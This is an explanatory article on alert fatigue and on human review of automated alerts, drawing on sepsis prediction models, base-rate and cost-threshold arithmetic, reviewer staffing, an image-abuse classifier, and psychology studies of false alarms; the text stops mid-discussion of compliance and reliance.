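# Alert fatigue and human verification of AI alerts before action

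## What happens between an alert and an action

An alert is a message from an automated system that a case may need action. The case might be a patient whose blood pressure is falling, a person on a security camera who seems to be holding a gun, a login from an unexpected country, or a chatbot conversation in which someone appears to be in danger. It might also be a command that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, needs permission to run. Organisations often have a person, called the reviewer, verify the alert by checking it against evidence before anyone acts on it.

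A person reviewing alerts may dismiss a true one after seeing many false or trivial ones, or may accept a false one because they trust the machine. The first failure is usually called alert fatigue, or alarm fatigue in hospitals. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, defines it as busy workers becoming desensitised to safety alerts and so ignoring them or failing to respond properly. The primer's editors last reviewed it in 2024, and it still reports no consensus on the best remedy.

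### One alert, step by step

Usually, a detector scores a case, a threshold turns the score into an alert, a filter may remove the alert, a reviewer checks it, and someone with authority acts. Alerts from COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction system, went through all five steps at two emergency departments in San Diego. Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that can kill within days, and early treatment helps. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) followed the system through its first five months of use, from December 2022 to April 2023.

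The detector is a neural network that calculates each patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. Every hour, the software pulls the patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medications from the electronic record, and the network calculates a new risk score from them. If the data are too unlike anything in the training set, the network outputs "indeterminate".

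Someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert. The San Diego team set it for a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that the system would flag 80% of the cases needing action. In earlier work, the positive predictive value at that setting (the share of alerts that are true) was 20.1%, so about four in five alerts would concern a patient without sepsis. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more patients with sepsis. Alarm manufacturers have a reason to prefer a low threshold. In the Boston Globe investigation *Patient alarms often unheard, unheeded*, Kowalczyk (2011) quotes Roger Mark of MIT as saying that a missed event exposes the manufacturer to a lawsuit, but if a nurse fails to look when the monitor beeps, the nurse gets the blame.

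At first, COMPOSER filtered its alerts with simple rules. It sent no alert for a patient who had left or died, had moved to comfort care, was no longer with the emergency nurses, or had already started the standard sepsis treatment. After a nurse responded to an alert, the system sent no more alerts for that patient for 8 or 12 hours, depending on the response.

In 2024 the hospital added a language model to the filter. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the new arrangement. A score above 0.75 still raises an alert directly. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of illnesses that resemble it, and a calculator ranks the possible diagnoses. An alert goes out only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes point to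 a bacterial infection. Over 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024, 58.2% of alerts were true with the language model and 25.1% without it, while sensitivity was 70.8% either way. The new filter probably made up for the true alerts it removed by adding others, since the old threshold was 0.6 and the new band starts at 0.5.

In the 2022–23 deployment, nurses reviewed the alerts. When a nurse opened a patient's chart, the alert appeared with the main factors behind the score. The nurse could answer that there was no suspected infection, that treatment or tests were already under way, or that a physician would be notified immediately. Nurses closed the chart without answering about 5.9% of alerts. The designers chose nurses because they open charts often, while an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and might never see the alert. There were only 235 alerts a month, or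 1.65 per nurse. By contrast, Kowalczyk reports an average of 942 alarms a day on a single 15-bed unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital.

Nurses chose to notify a physician for about 55% of the alerts. If only one alert in five was true, as the earlier work suggested, then nurses passed on at least 35 false alarms for every 100 alerts. This was not necessarily a mistake, since passing on an alert takes one message and the physician looks again, but it left much of the verification to the physician.

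The physician also has the authority to order antibiotics or fluids, and only such an order changes anything for the patient. Boussina and colleagues estimated that a typical patient waited 7.7 hours from arrival to antibiotics when the nurse had promised to notify a physician, and 14.5 hours when the nurse had suspected no infection. Some of that gap presumably reflects the nurses' judgement, because they would have notified physicians about the patients who looked sickest. After the system was introduced, in-hospital mortality among sepsis patients was 9.5%, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model built on earlier data had predicted. The study was a before-and-after comparison without randomisation. It did not measure outcomes for patients who turned out not to have sepsis, so it could not estimate any harm from false alarms, such as the effects of unnecessary antibiotics.

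### Four outcomes and the rates that describe them

At the moment when the system either raises an alert or does not, every case falls into one of four boxes.

| | The case needed action | The case needed no action |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | True alert | False alarm |
| **No alert** | Miss | Correct silence |

When a reviewer dismisses a true alert, the result is also a miss, because the case needed action and did not get it. Anyone who investigates a miss therefore has to find out whether the detector failed to flag the case or the reviewer dismissed the alert.

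The usual rates can all be calculated from this table. The base rate is the share of all cases that belong in the left-hand column. Sensitivity is the share of the left-hand column that produced an alert. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases, in the right-hand column, that produced an alert. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts, in the top row, that are true. People often confuse these last two. A detector can flag only a tiny fraction of harmless cases and still produce mostly false alarms if harmless cases greatly outnumber the others.

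"False alarm" here means any alert about a case that needed no action, which is broader than the engineering definition. *Clinical Alarms* (2011), the report of a summit that the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation held with US regulators and safety bodies, reprints the international standard for medical devices, which defines a false positive as an alarm with no valid triggering event. If someone sets a heart rate limit too tight and the patient's heart rate crosses it, the alarm is valid under the standard, even though the nurse has nothing to do. Most hospital counts use the broader meaning. *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, estimates that 85 to 99 percent of alarm signals need no clinical intervention. The causes it lists include tight limits as well as dried-out electrodes and misplaced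 sensors.

Someone also has to decide, usually afterwards, whether an alert was true or false, and the answer depends on what the alert was meant to detect. Two clinicians on the San Diego team reviewed 50 of the newer system's false positives and agreed that in 31 of them there had been reason to suspect a bacterial infection when the alert fired. Those 31 were false alarms if the alert was meant to identify patients with sepsis, but most of them were probably worth raising if it was meant to identify patients a doctor should look at. An organisation that hasn't chosen between these definitions beforehand cannot say what share of its alerts are true.

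### Dismissing a true alert, accepting a false one

In *Deciding with the machine*, an editorial on nursing and AI, Limongi (2026) imagines two scenes that could occur in the same hospital. In the first, a ward nurse receives the third sepsis alert of the night for patients who seem stable on examination. After weeks of false positives, dismissing the alert has become a reflex. In the second, a novice delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system has not flagged anything.

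The ward nurse is showing alert fatigue, a declining response to alerts after exposure to many, especially false or trivial ones. The novice is showing automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence supports. Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the system did not flag it, and Limongi extends the term to a failure to act on a problem. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when a physician starts antibiotics because of a false sepsis alert.

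Telling fatigue from good judgement is harder than these scenes suggest. An override is a reviewer's decision to dismiss an alert or to proceed despite it, and many overrides are right. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, warns against treating the word as a synonym for fatigue or unsafe care, since the alert may have been a duplicate, a known exception or badly timed. If four alerts in five are false, a reviewer who sorts them perfectly will override 80% of all alerts, but so might one who has stopped reading them. A seeded test can help tell these reviewers apart by placing a case with a known answer among the real alerts to see whether the reviewer catches it.

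Alert fatigue and automation bias can occur in the same workplace because both involve a shallow check, even though fatigue looks like too little trust in machines and automation bias like too much. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review of medication alerts, adopts the view that heavy alerting moves clinicians from deliberate analysis to quick rules of thumb. People using a rule of thumb give whatever answer has usually worked before, so they tend to dismiss alerts if nearly all past ones were false and accept them if nearly all were right.

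*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 study of junior doctors in Australian cities, raises the possibility that hurried doctors may come to accept AI alerts automatically because more of them are true. As far as the researchers knew, the doctors in the study had used only older, rule-based alerts, so this is a conjecture rather than a finding. It is plausible, though, and would explain how the same nurse could silence a bedside monitor without looking up and pass on a sepsis alert without examining the patient. If it is right, better alerts still need to be checked, but the error supervisors should look for changes from dismissing true alerts to accepting false ones.

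### Where the ideas came from

Much of the vocabulary of alert fatigue comes from hospital monitors. Kowalczyk recounts that in 2002 the Joint Commission reviewed 23 patients who had died or fallen into a coma after their ventilators malfunctioned. In 65% of the cases, staff had not responded to the alarms, had set them incorrectly or had not heard them. The commission made alarm safety a national goal in 2004 but dropped it a year later, believing the problem was largely solved. In January 2010, a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital died while his monitor signalled a falling heart rate for about 20 minutes. None of the ten nurses on duty could recall hearing the beeps. Someone had turned off the monitor's crisis alarm, and investigators did not say why. A meeting of AAMI and its partners in October 2011 ended without a standard definition of alarm fatigue.

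Writers on the subject often quote death counts from this period that include more than ignored alarms. PSNet attributes more than 200 deaths over five years to failures to heed monitor alarms, citing the Globe, which reported 216 deaths between 2005 and mid-2010 "in which problems with monitor alarms occurred". According to Kowalczyk, ECRI, a non-profit research group, searched the US Food and Drug Administration's database of device incidents for the words "death", "alarm" and "monitor", and the reporter read and sorted the results. In 40 of the cases the alarm never sounded, usually because staff had not programmed the machine properly or switched it on. In 25, staff had silenced it, by accident or on purpose. In nearly 100, the manufacturer could not determine what had gone wrong or was still looking into it.

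The FDA's figure is larger, but it doesn't count cases of alarm fatigue either. HCPLive's *growing alarm over alarm fatigue in hospitals* reproduces the agency's January 2011 notice, which cites 566 reports of deaths "related to the alarms on monitoring devices" from 2005 through 2008. One of the notice's examples is a monitor that gave no alarm because its rhythm detection was off. The Joint Commission gives the same figure for January 2005 to June 2010, apparently in error, since AAMI also describes a four-year period. The commission's own database recorded 80 alarm-related deaths from January 2009 to June 2012. Hospitals' reports to it are mostly voluntary, and the commission warns against drawing conclusions about frequency from them.

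ECRI found 35 deaths related to monitor alarms in Pennsylvania since mid-2004, and alarm fatigue played a part in nine. That figure comes nearest to isolating the role of fatigue, and Kowalczyk describes Pennsylvania as the state with the most robust reporting of medical errors. Experts believe that hospitals everywhere under-report such deaths, so the true toll, which nobody has established, could be well above any of these numbers.

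PSNet contrasts hospitals with aircraft cockpits, where designers keep minor alerts to a minimum and reserve warnings for highly consequential events. Control rooms, like hospitals, have often had too many minor alerts. After a fatal train collision in Washington in 2009, federal investigators found that the dispatchers' system had been producing about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, and concluded that this would have thoroughly desensitised the dispatchers.

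Much of the research on alert fatigue comes from prescribing software, which warns doctors about drug interactions and wrong doses. According to PSNet, clinicians override the vast majority of these warnings, including those the software marks as critical.

Machine learning was then used both to raise alerts and to sort them. Computer security has a large literature on sorting alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications from 2015 to 2026 on how AI can help the teams that watch an organisation's networks for intrusions. It divides the work into filtering alerts, ranking them, linking related ones and, most recently, using generative models to add context for the analyst.

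AI agents have since added another kind of alert, the request for approval. A bedside alarm reports something that has already happened to a patient, who goes without help if the nurse does nothing. An agent's request concerns an action it has not yet taken. If the reviewer does nothing, the work stops, but a careless click on "approve" lets the command run.

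## Estimating how many alerts will be true

Before switching on a detector, an organisation can estimate from only the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate what share of alerts will be true.

### From the base rate to the share of true alerts

Suppose a system examines 10,000 cases a day and 10 of them need action, a base rate of 0.1%. With a sensitivity of 90%, the system flags 9 of the 10. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, it also flags about 200 of the 9,990 harmless cases. Reviewers receive about 209 alerts, and 9 of them, about 4%, are true. Checking them all at three minutes each takes over ten hours.

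In general, true alerts as a share of all cases equal the base rate times the sensitivity. False alarms equal the share of harmless cases times the false-alarm rate. The positive predictive value is the true alerts divided by the sum of the two:

**positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]**

Overall accuracy is close to useless when the base rate is low. A vendor could truthfully advertise this detector as about 98% accurate, but a detector that never raised an alert would be about 99.9% accurate.

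Better sensitivity barely helps here. Catching all 10 cases would raise the share of true alerts to only 4.8%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% instead would raise it to 31%, as would using the same detector on a group where ten times as many cases need action. For half the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

Trials often make alerts look much more reliable than they are in use. If a team tests the detector on a set of cases where half need action, 98% of its alerts will be true, even though its sensitivity and false-alarm rate are the same. Small trials can also mislead, because a detector that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless cases might still have a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would mean 100 false alarms a day in the example.

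### What a reviewer changes

Suppose a reviewer then accepts 80% of true alerts and 5% of false ones. The reviewer would accept about 7 of the 9 true alerts and 10 of the 200 false ones. About 42% of accepted alerts would then be true, about ten times the share before review. But the detector and reviewer together would catch only 72% of the original cases, because the reviewer dismisses a fifth of the true alerts.

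The calculation is easier to extend using odds, the number of cases needing action divided by the number that don't. Before any alert, the odds are 10 to 9,990, or about 0.001. An alert multiplies them by 45, the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. The reviewer's acceptance multiplies them again by 80 ÷ 5, or 16. The final odds are about 0.72, or a probability of 42%.

A second reviewer with the same rates would raise the share of alerts that are true to 92% and lower the share of cases caught to 58%. These figures assume the two reviewers make mistakes independently, but two people looking at the same blurry image will probably make some of the same mistakes. An organisation should also measure its reviewers on false alarms from its own detector. Those are the harmless cases that most resemble real ones, so a reviewer who wrongly accepts 5% of randomly chosen harmless cases will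 likely accept more than 5% of these.

### How probable an alert must be before someone acts

Whether 4% or 42% is high enough depends on the action. Let *p* be the probability that the case needs action, *F* the cost of a false action and *M* the cost of a miss. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Doing nothing is a mistake with probability *p*, and its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Acting is the cheaper choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

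**act when *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)**

*M* should include only the harm that the action would have prevented. If an ambulance would arrive too late to help, failing to send it does little harm, however sick the patient is.

After a camera alert about a possible gun, a guard could phone the front desk, or the police could send armed officers. A needless phone call wastes a minute or two, but a needless armed response could end with officers shooting someone who was holding an umbrella. If, for illustration, failing to make a needed call is 100 times as bad as making a needless one, the threshold for calling is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. If a needless armed response is half as bad as failing to send a needed one, the threshold for sending officers is one in three.

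At the rates in the worked example, an unchecked alert has a 4% chance of being true, which is high enough to justify the phone call but far too low to justify sending officers. An alert that the reviewer has accepted has a 42% chance, which is above the threshold for sending officers, although 10 of every 17 armed responses would still be to false alarms. Someone who thought a needless armed response was as bad as a missed one would set that threshold at 50% and first ask for more evidence, which the phone call might provide.

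The same numbers can be used to identify when a check is not worth making. About 0.9% of the alerts that the reviewer dismisses are true, just below the threshold for calling. Calling about all 209 alerts would mean 200 needless calls a day. Calling only about accepted alerts would mean 10 needless calls and 1.8 missed cases. If each missed case counts as 100 needless calls, the total is equivalent to 190 needless calls. Ten hours of review would therefore save the equivalent of ten calls. The review is still indispensable for the armed response.

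People will disagree about how bad a miss is compared with a false action, but they can work backwards from a probability threshold they already use. A hospital or police force that acts on any alert with at least a 20% chance of being true is treating a miss as four times as bad as a false action, and it can ask whether it believes that. That minimum probability applies to each alert, and an alert that barely crossed the score threshold is usually less likely to be true than the average alert. A team that lowers the score threshold until the average alert only just justifies action has therefore lowered it too far.

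### From the number of alerts to the number of reviewers

The 209 alerts in the example take 10.4 hours to check. If they can wait until the next morning, checking them takes about two full-time reviewers, weekends included. If someone has to look at each one within minutes, the organisation needs a reviewer on duty around the clock, which takes more than four people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

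The reviewer on duty would be busy a little over 40% of the time, and the idle time keeps waits short. If alerts arrive at random and each check takes exactly three minutes, an alert waits about a minute on average before the reviewer can start. If the number of alerts doubles, the reviewer is busy 87% of the time and the average wait grows to ten minutes. Waits are longer still when alerts come in clusters.

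The control rooms of refineries and chemical plants have had numerical limits on alarms for decades. In early control rooms, every alarm needed its own wiring and a place on a panel, so engineers added few. Digital control made alarms almost free, and installers began attaching them to nearly everything. The usual benchmarks now come from EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard.

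| Average alarms per operator in normal running | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Fewer than one every 10 minutes (about 150 a day) | Very likely acceptable under both documents |
| One every 5 minutes (about 300 a day) | Manageable under EEMUA 191; the most an operator can manage under ISA-18.2 |
| One every 2 minutes | Likely to be over-demanding under EEMUA 191 |
| More than one a minute | Very likely unacceptable under EEMUA 191 |

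Because averages can hide the worst moments, ISA-18.2 also defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes and sets a target of less than about 1% of the time in flood.

The worked example's rate of one alert every seven minutes falls between the acceptable rate and the upper limit. But the benchmarks come from industrial experience and count alarms rather than minutes of work. Six alerts an hour may suit an operator who can deal with each in a minute or two. If each check takes 15 minutes, six alerts create 90 minutes of work every hour. The Johns Hopkins unit with 942 alarms a day had one every 92 seconds, and spending three minutes on each would have kept two nurses busy around the clock.

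An organisation without enough reviewers to check every alert has to raise the threshold or filter the alerts. Otherwise reviewers will skim or skip some, which in effect sets a threshold that nobody knows.

### The Epic sepsis model

Real detectors seldom have one fixed sensitivity and false-alarm rate, as the history of one sepsis model illustrates. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552, or 7%, involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Its sensitivity was therefore 33%, its false-alarm rate 17% and its positive predictive value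 12%.

Many of the true alerts were also for patients whom doctors were already treating. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospitalisations it flagged.

Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says the company's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which the researcher considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

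In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which a hospital can train on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions over 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. With each version's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. In August 2025, 95 organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the original.

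The results for the new version provide a check on the formula. The small differences in the last two columns come from rounding.

| Health system | Base rate | False-alarm rate | Share true, by the formula | Share true, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 12% | 25% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 6% | 27% | 25% |
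| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 22% | 20% |

Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, yet a smaller share of Michigan's alerts were true, because the model flagged patients without sepsis four times as often there. The researchers suggest that the model performs less well on the complicated patients at large referral hospitals. The score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alerts or miss far more cases than it expected.

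The 60% sensitivity leaves out some of the hardest cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and so excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

Error rates can differ just as much between groups of patients in the same hospitals. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the new version without local training on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. Only 14% of alerts were true for patients over 69, against 23% for those under 34, even though sepsis was ten times as common in the older group. This was because the model flagged 32% of older patients without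 sepsis and under 1% of younger ones. The lower false-alarm rate in the younger group came with a sensitivity of only 35%.

The share of true alerts also depends on whether one counts patients or alerts. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so it can flag the same patient many times. Counting each hospitalisation once, Tuttle and colleagues found 6 false alerts for every true one. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a score, they found 24. Wong, Currey and colleagues got a similar result, with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The hourly count is somewhat strict, since it treats an alert ten hours before sepsis as false even though a doctor might have found it useful. But it is closer to what a nurse experiences if the software repeats its alerts. The count per patient is the better guide when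 one review is enough for the whole stay.

Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that hospitals silence repeat alerts. They found that an eight-hour pause greatly reduced the number of alerts. In the Boston data, though, the same pause reduced the model's performance to little better than chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts about patients who did develop sepsis.

The share of alerts that are true depends on the definition of sepsis, even with the same patients and scores. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained copy of the new version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham without showing clinicians the scores. The base rate was 2.9% under Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, and 1.2% under the one that American hospitals use for quality reporting.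 With thresholds that balanced sensitivity against false alarms, 11.4% of flagged encounters were true under the research definition and 6.8% under the reporting one.

The model was better at telling patients with sepsis from those without it under the reporting definition. The usual measure of this, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, was 0.94 under the reporting definition and 0.89 under the research one. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. This chance doesn't depend on the base rate, so a hospital cannot tell from it how many alerts will be true.

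Dutta and colleagues also applied a version of the cost rule. Their decision curves compare the model with treating everyone and treating nobody, over a range of probability thresholds at which a doctor might act. The benefit depended on the definition by this measure too. At 11.4%, staff would evaluate nearly nine patients to find one with sepsis, which is worthwhile on average if a needless evaluation is less than about an eighth as bad as a miss. That seems likely for a blood test and a few minutes at the bedside, but is less clear for a course of antibiotics. A doctor also cannot compare the model's score directly with such a threshold, because a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

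Published figures are a poor substitute for a local trial. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites positive predictive values from 5.8% to 54% for sepsis alerts in emergency departments alone.

### OpenAI's image classifier

An organisation can sometimes reduce false alarms without missing more cases. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that flags possible images of child sexual abuse. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones.

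These two figures are enough to calculate how much the share of true flags changed, whatever the base rate. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 were abusive. The new one would flag 520, including the same 200, so the share of true flags would rise from 20% to 38%. The number of true flags stays the same while the total falls to 0.52 of what it was, so the share grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.52, or 1.92. This agrees with OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse.

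False flags fall by more than 48%, because all the images no longer flagged are harmless. In this example they fall from 800 to 320, a cut of 60%. If all of the old tool's true flags are among the remaining 52%, then at most 52% of its flags were true. Reviewers gain more than time, because this work exposes them to traumatic images.

Two companies that tried the classifier early have reported results. At fal, a platform for generating images and video, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, which makes video software, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The figures aren't directly comparable because fal counted only high-confidence flags and a company might confirm a flag without banning anyone. Even if both companies counted the same way, the share of true flags would vary with how common abusive images are on each platform.

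An overall count of abusive images found can also hide which children go unprotected. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) cites results that OpenAI published with the classifier. The classifier's main signal caught about 61% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. If the test images resemble real ones, the classifier misses abuse of Black children at least two and a half times as often. Reviewers cannot correct this by checking flags more carefully, because they never see the missed images.

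## How repeated alerts change people's responses

Reviewers who see many alerts often respond to fewer of them, or respond more slowly or less carefully. Researchers have proposed at least five explanations, and the right remedy depends on which of them apply. For example, removing false alarms should help if reviewers have stopped trusting the system, while changing how an alert looks should help if they have grown used to it.

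| Explanation | What weakens the response | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of trust (the cry-wolf effect) | Experience of false alarms | People ignore later alarms or respond late, even to true ones |
| Probability matching | A low share of true alarms | People respond to roughly the share of alarms that are true |
| Desensitisation | Repeated exposure to the same alert | The response starts high and declines, even if the alert stays equally accurate |
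| Overload | Too many alerts, or too much else to think about | The response falls in complicated cases and recovers when the load drops |
| Rare targets | Few true cases among those examined | People who do look still miss more of the true cases |

The classic account of the cry-wolf effect is *Cry Wolf* (1984), by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz. The cry-wolf effect, desensitisation and overload can operate at once, but some definitions of alert fatigue assume that one of them is the cause. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere et al., 2018) quotes a definition in which physicians respond less to a type of alert because repeated exposure desensitises them to it. A study that adopts this definition rules out overload as the cause before any data are collected.

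### Responding to a share of the alarms

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of people matched their response rate to the expected share of true alarms. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or to none. In the experiment, 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms interrupted them, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true.

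Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell which alarms are true. If 30% are true, a person who ignores every alarm will be right 70% of the time, while a person who responds to a random 30% will be right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7).

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) found less matching when they looked at people individually. In the first of four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm system flagged faulty products. The system always had a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The researchers varied the share of alarms that were true from 10% to 90% by changing how many products were faulty.

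With practice, students whose alarms were 10% true responded to about 16% of them, and those whose alarms were at least 70% true responded to almost all. These averages resemble probability matching, in which people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true, but individual students differed widely. Of the 35 students for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. A hospital ward that answers half its alarms could likewise have some nurses who answer almost every one and others who answer almost none.

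Ignoring the alarms was often the best policy in this experiment, because missing a real problem carried the same penalty as acting on a false alarm, and students who ignored alarms had more time for their other task. Ignoring alarms would be a serious mistake where a miss does far more harm than an unnecessary check.

### Checking an alarm before responding

Students in the first experiment could not verify alarms. In the second, they could look at the underlying data, but this took time away from their other task. Checking became the most common response even when 90% of alarms were false, and the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. In the third experiment, Manzey and colleagues doubled the effort of checking and found little change.

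In the fourth experiment, adding another task to the workload had a larger effect. The students now ignored most alarms without checking them when 10% were true, and accepted most without checking when 70% were true.

This is good evidence that having time to check matters, at least in the short run. The students had practised with the system, knew its error rates and worked with it for under an hour. The experiments don't show whether people would still check after six months in which nine in ten alarms had been false.

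### False alarms outside the laboratory

Research on weather warnings has examined the effects of false alarms over years, with mixed results. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that warnings for hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time at prompting people to act in advance. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter similarly found in 2009 that American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

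Joseph Trainor and colleagues surveyed residents in tornado-prone areas in 2015 and found that people were less likely to protect themselves in counties with more false warnings. But residents' impressions of how often warnings were false had little relation to the actual rate. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest cry-wolf explanation, that people lose trust because they notice false alarms. Local habits, or advice from neighbours and officials, might explain the effect instead.

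Other studies found no such decline. *Reconsidering The "Conventional Wisdom" Of The Relationship Between False Alarms And Risk Beliefs* surveyed people about dangerous weather and false alarms they had experienced, and their answers went against the cry-wolf prediction. However, the survey measured beliefs about danger and whether people wanted warnings, and people who want warnings may still not act on them.

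Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) covers an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington. Participants received advice on whether to treat roads against ice. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, and slightly lowering the rate did not significantly change whether people followed the advice.

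Air traffic controllers also receive many false alerts about aircraft on course to come too close to each other. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) found little sign of a cry-wolf effect in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*. Controllers had often dealt with the problem before the alert sounded. Because they already watch the radar, they can judge an alert against what they know. A resident who hears a tornado siren usually has much less information, which may partly explain why the two kinds of study disagree.

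### Missing what rarely appears

A reviewer who examines every alert in good faith can still miss a larger share of the true ones when true alerts are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

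Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe added test mammograms to the normal work of a breast-screening programme, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers there, but about 12% when they read a set in which half the images showed cancer. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner and to need stronger evidence before they report a target.

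The detector removes most harmless cases before a reviewer sees them, so what matters for the reviewer is how rare true alerts are among all alerts. In the earlier worked example, the detector made true cases 40 times as common, but still only 4% of alerts were true. A reviewer who catches 80% of true alerts in a test where half the alerts are true will therefore probably catch a smaller share at work.

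These experiments used images, and the effect could be larger or smaller for someone reading security logs or chat messages. Greater trust in the detector would not necessarily eliminate the effect, because it also occurs in people who have no detector.

### Compliance and reliance

An alarm system can change what people do both when it sounds and when it is silent. Joachim Meyer, an engineer who studies how people use warnings, called the response to an alarm compliance and the response to silence reliance. For example, a nurse complies with a monitor by going to the bedside when it sounds, and relies on it by doing paperwork because it is quiet.

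In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. A person deciding how to respond to an alarm needs to know how often alarms are true, not how many problems the system misses. While the system is silent, the person needs to know how often silence means that all is well, and false alarms are irrelevant.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. One group had no alarm for the gauge, and another had an alarm that was always right. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. A fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

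Misses had the effect the theory predicted. When the miss-prone alarm sounded, students responded in about 0.4 seconds, as fast as students with the perfect alarm. False alarms slowed the response to true alarms to 1.7 seconds, although more than half of the alarms were true. Students with no alarm took 0.9 seconds.

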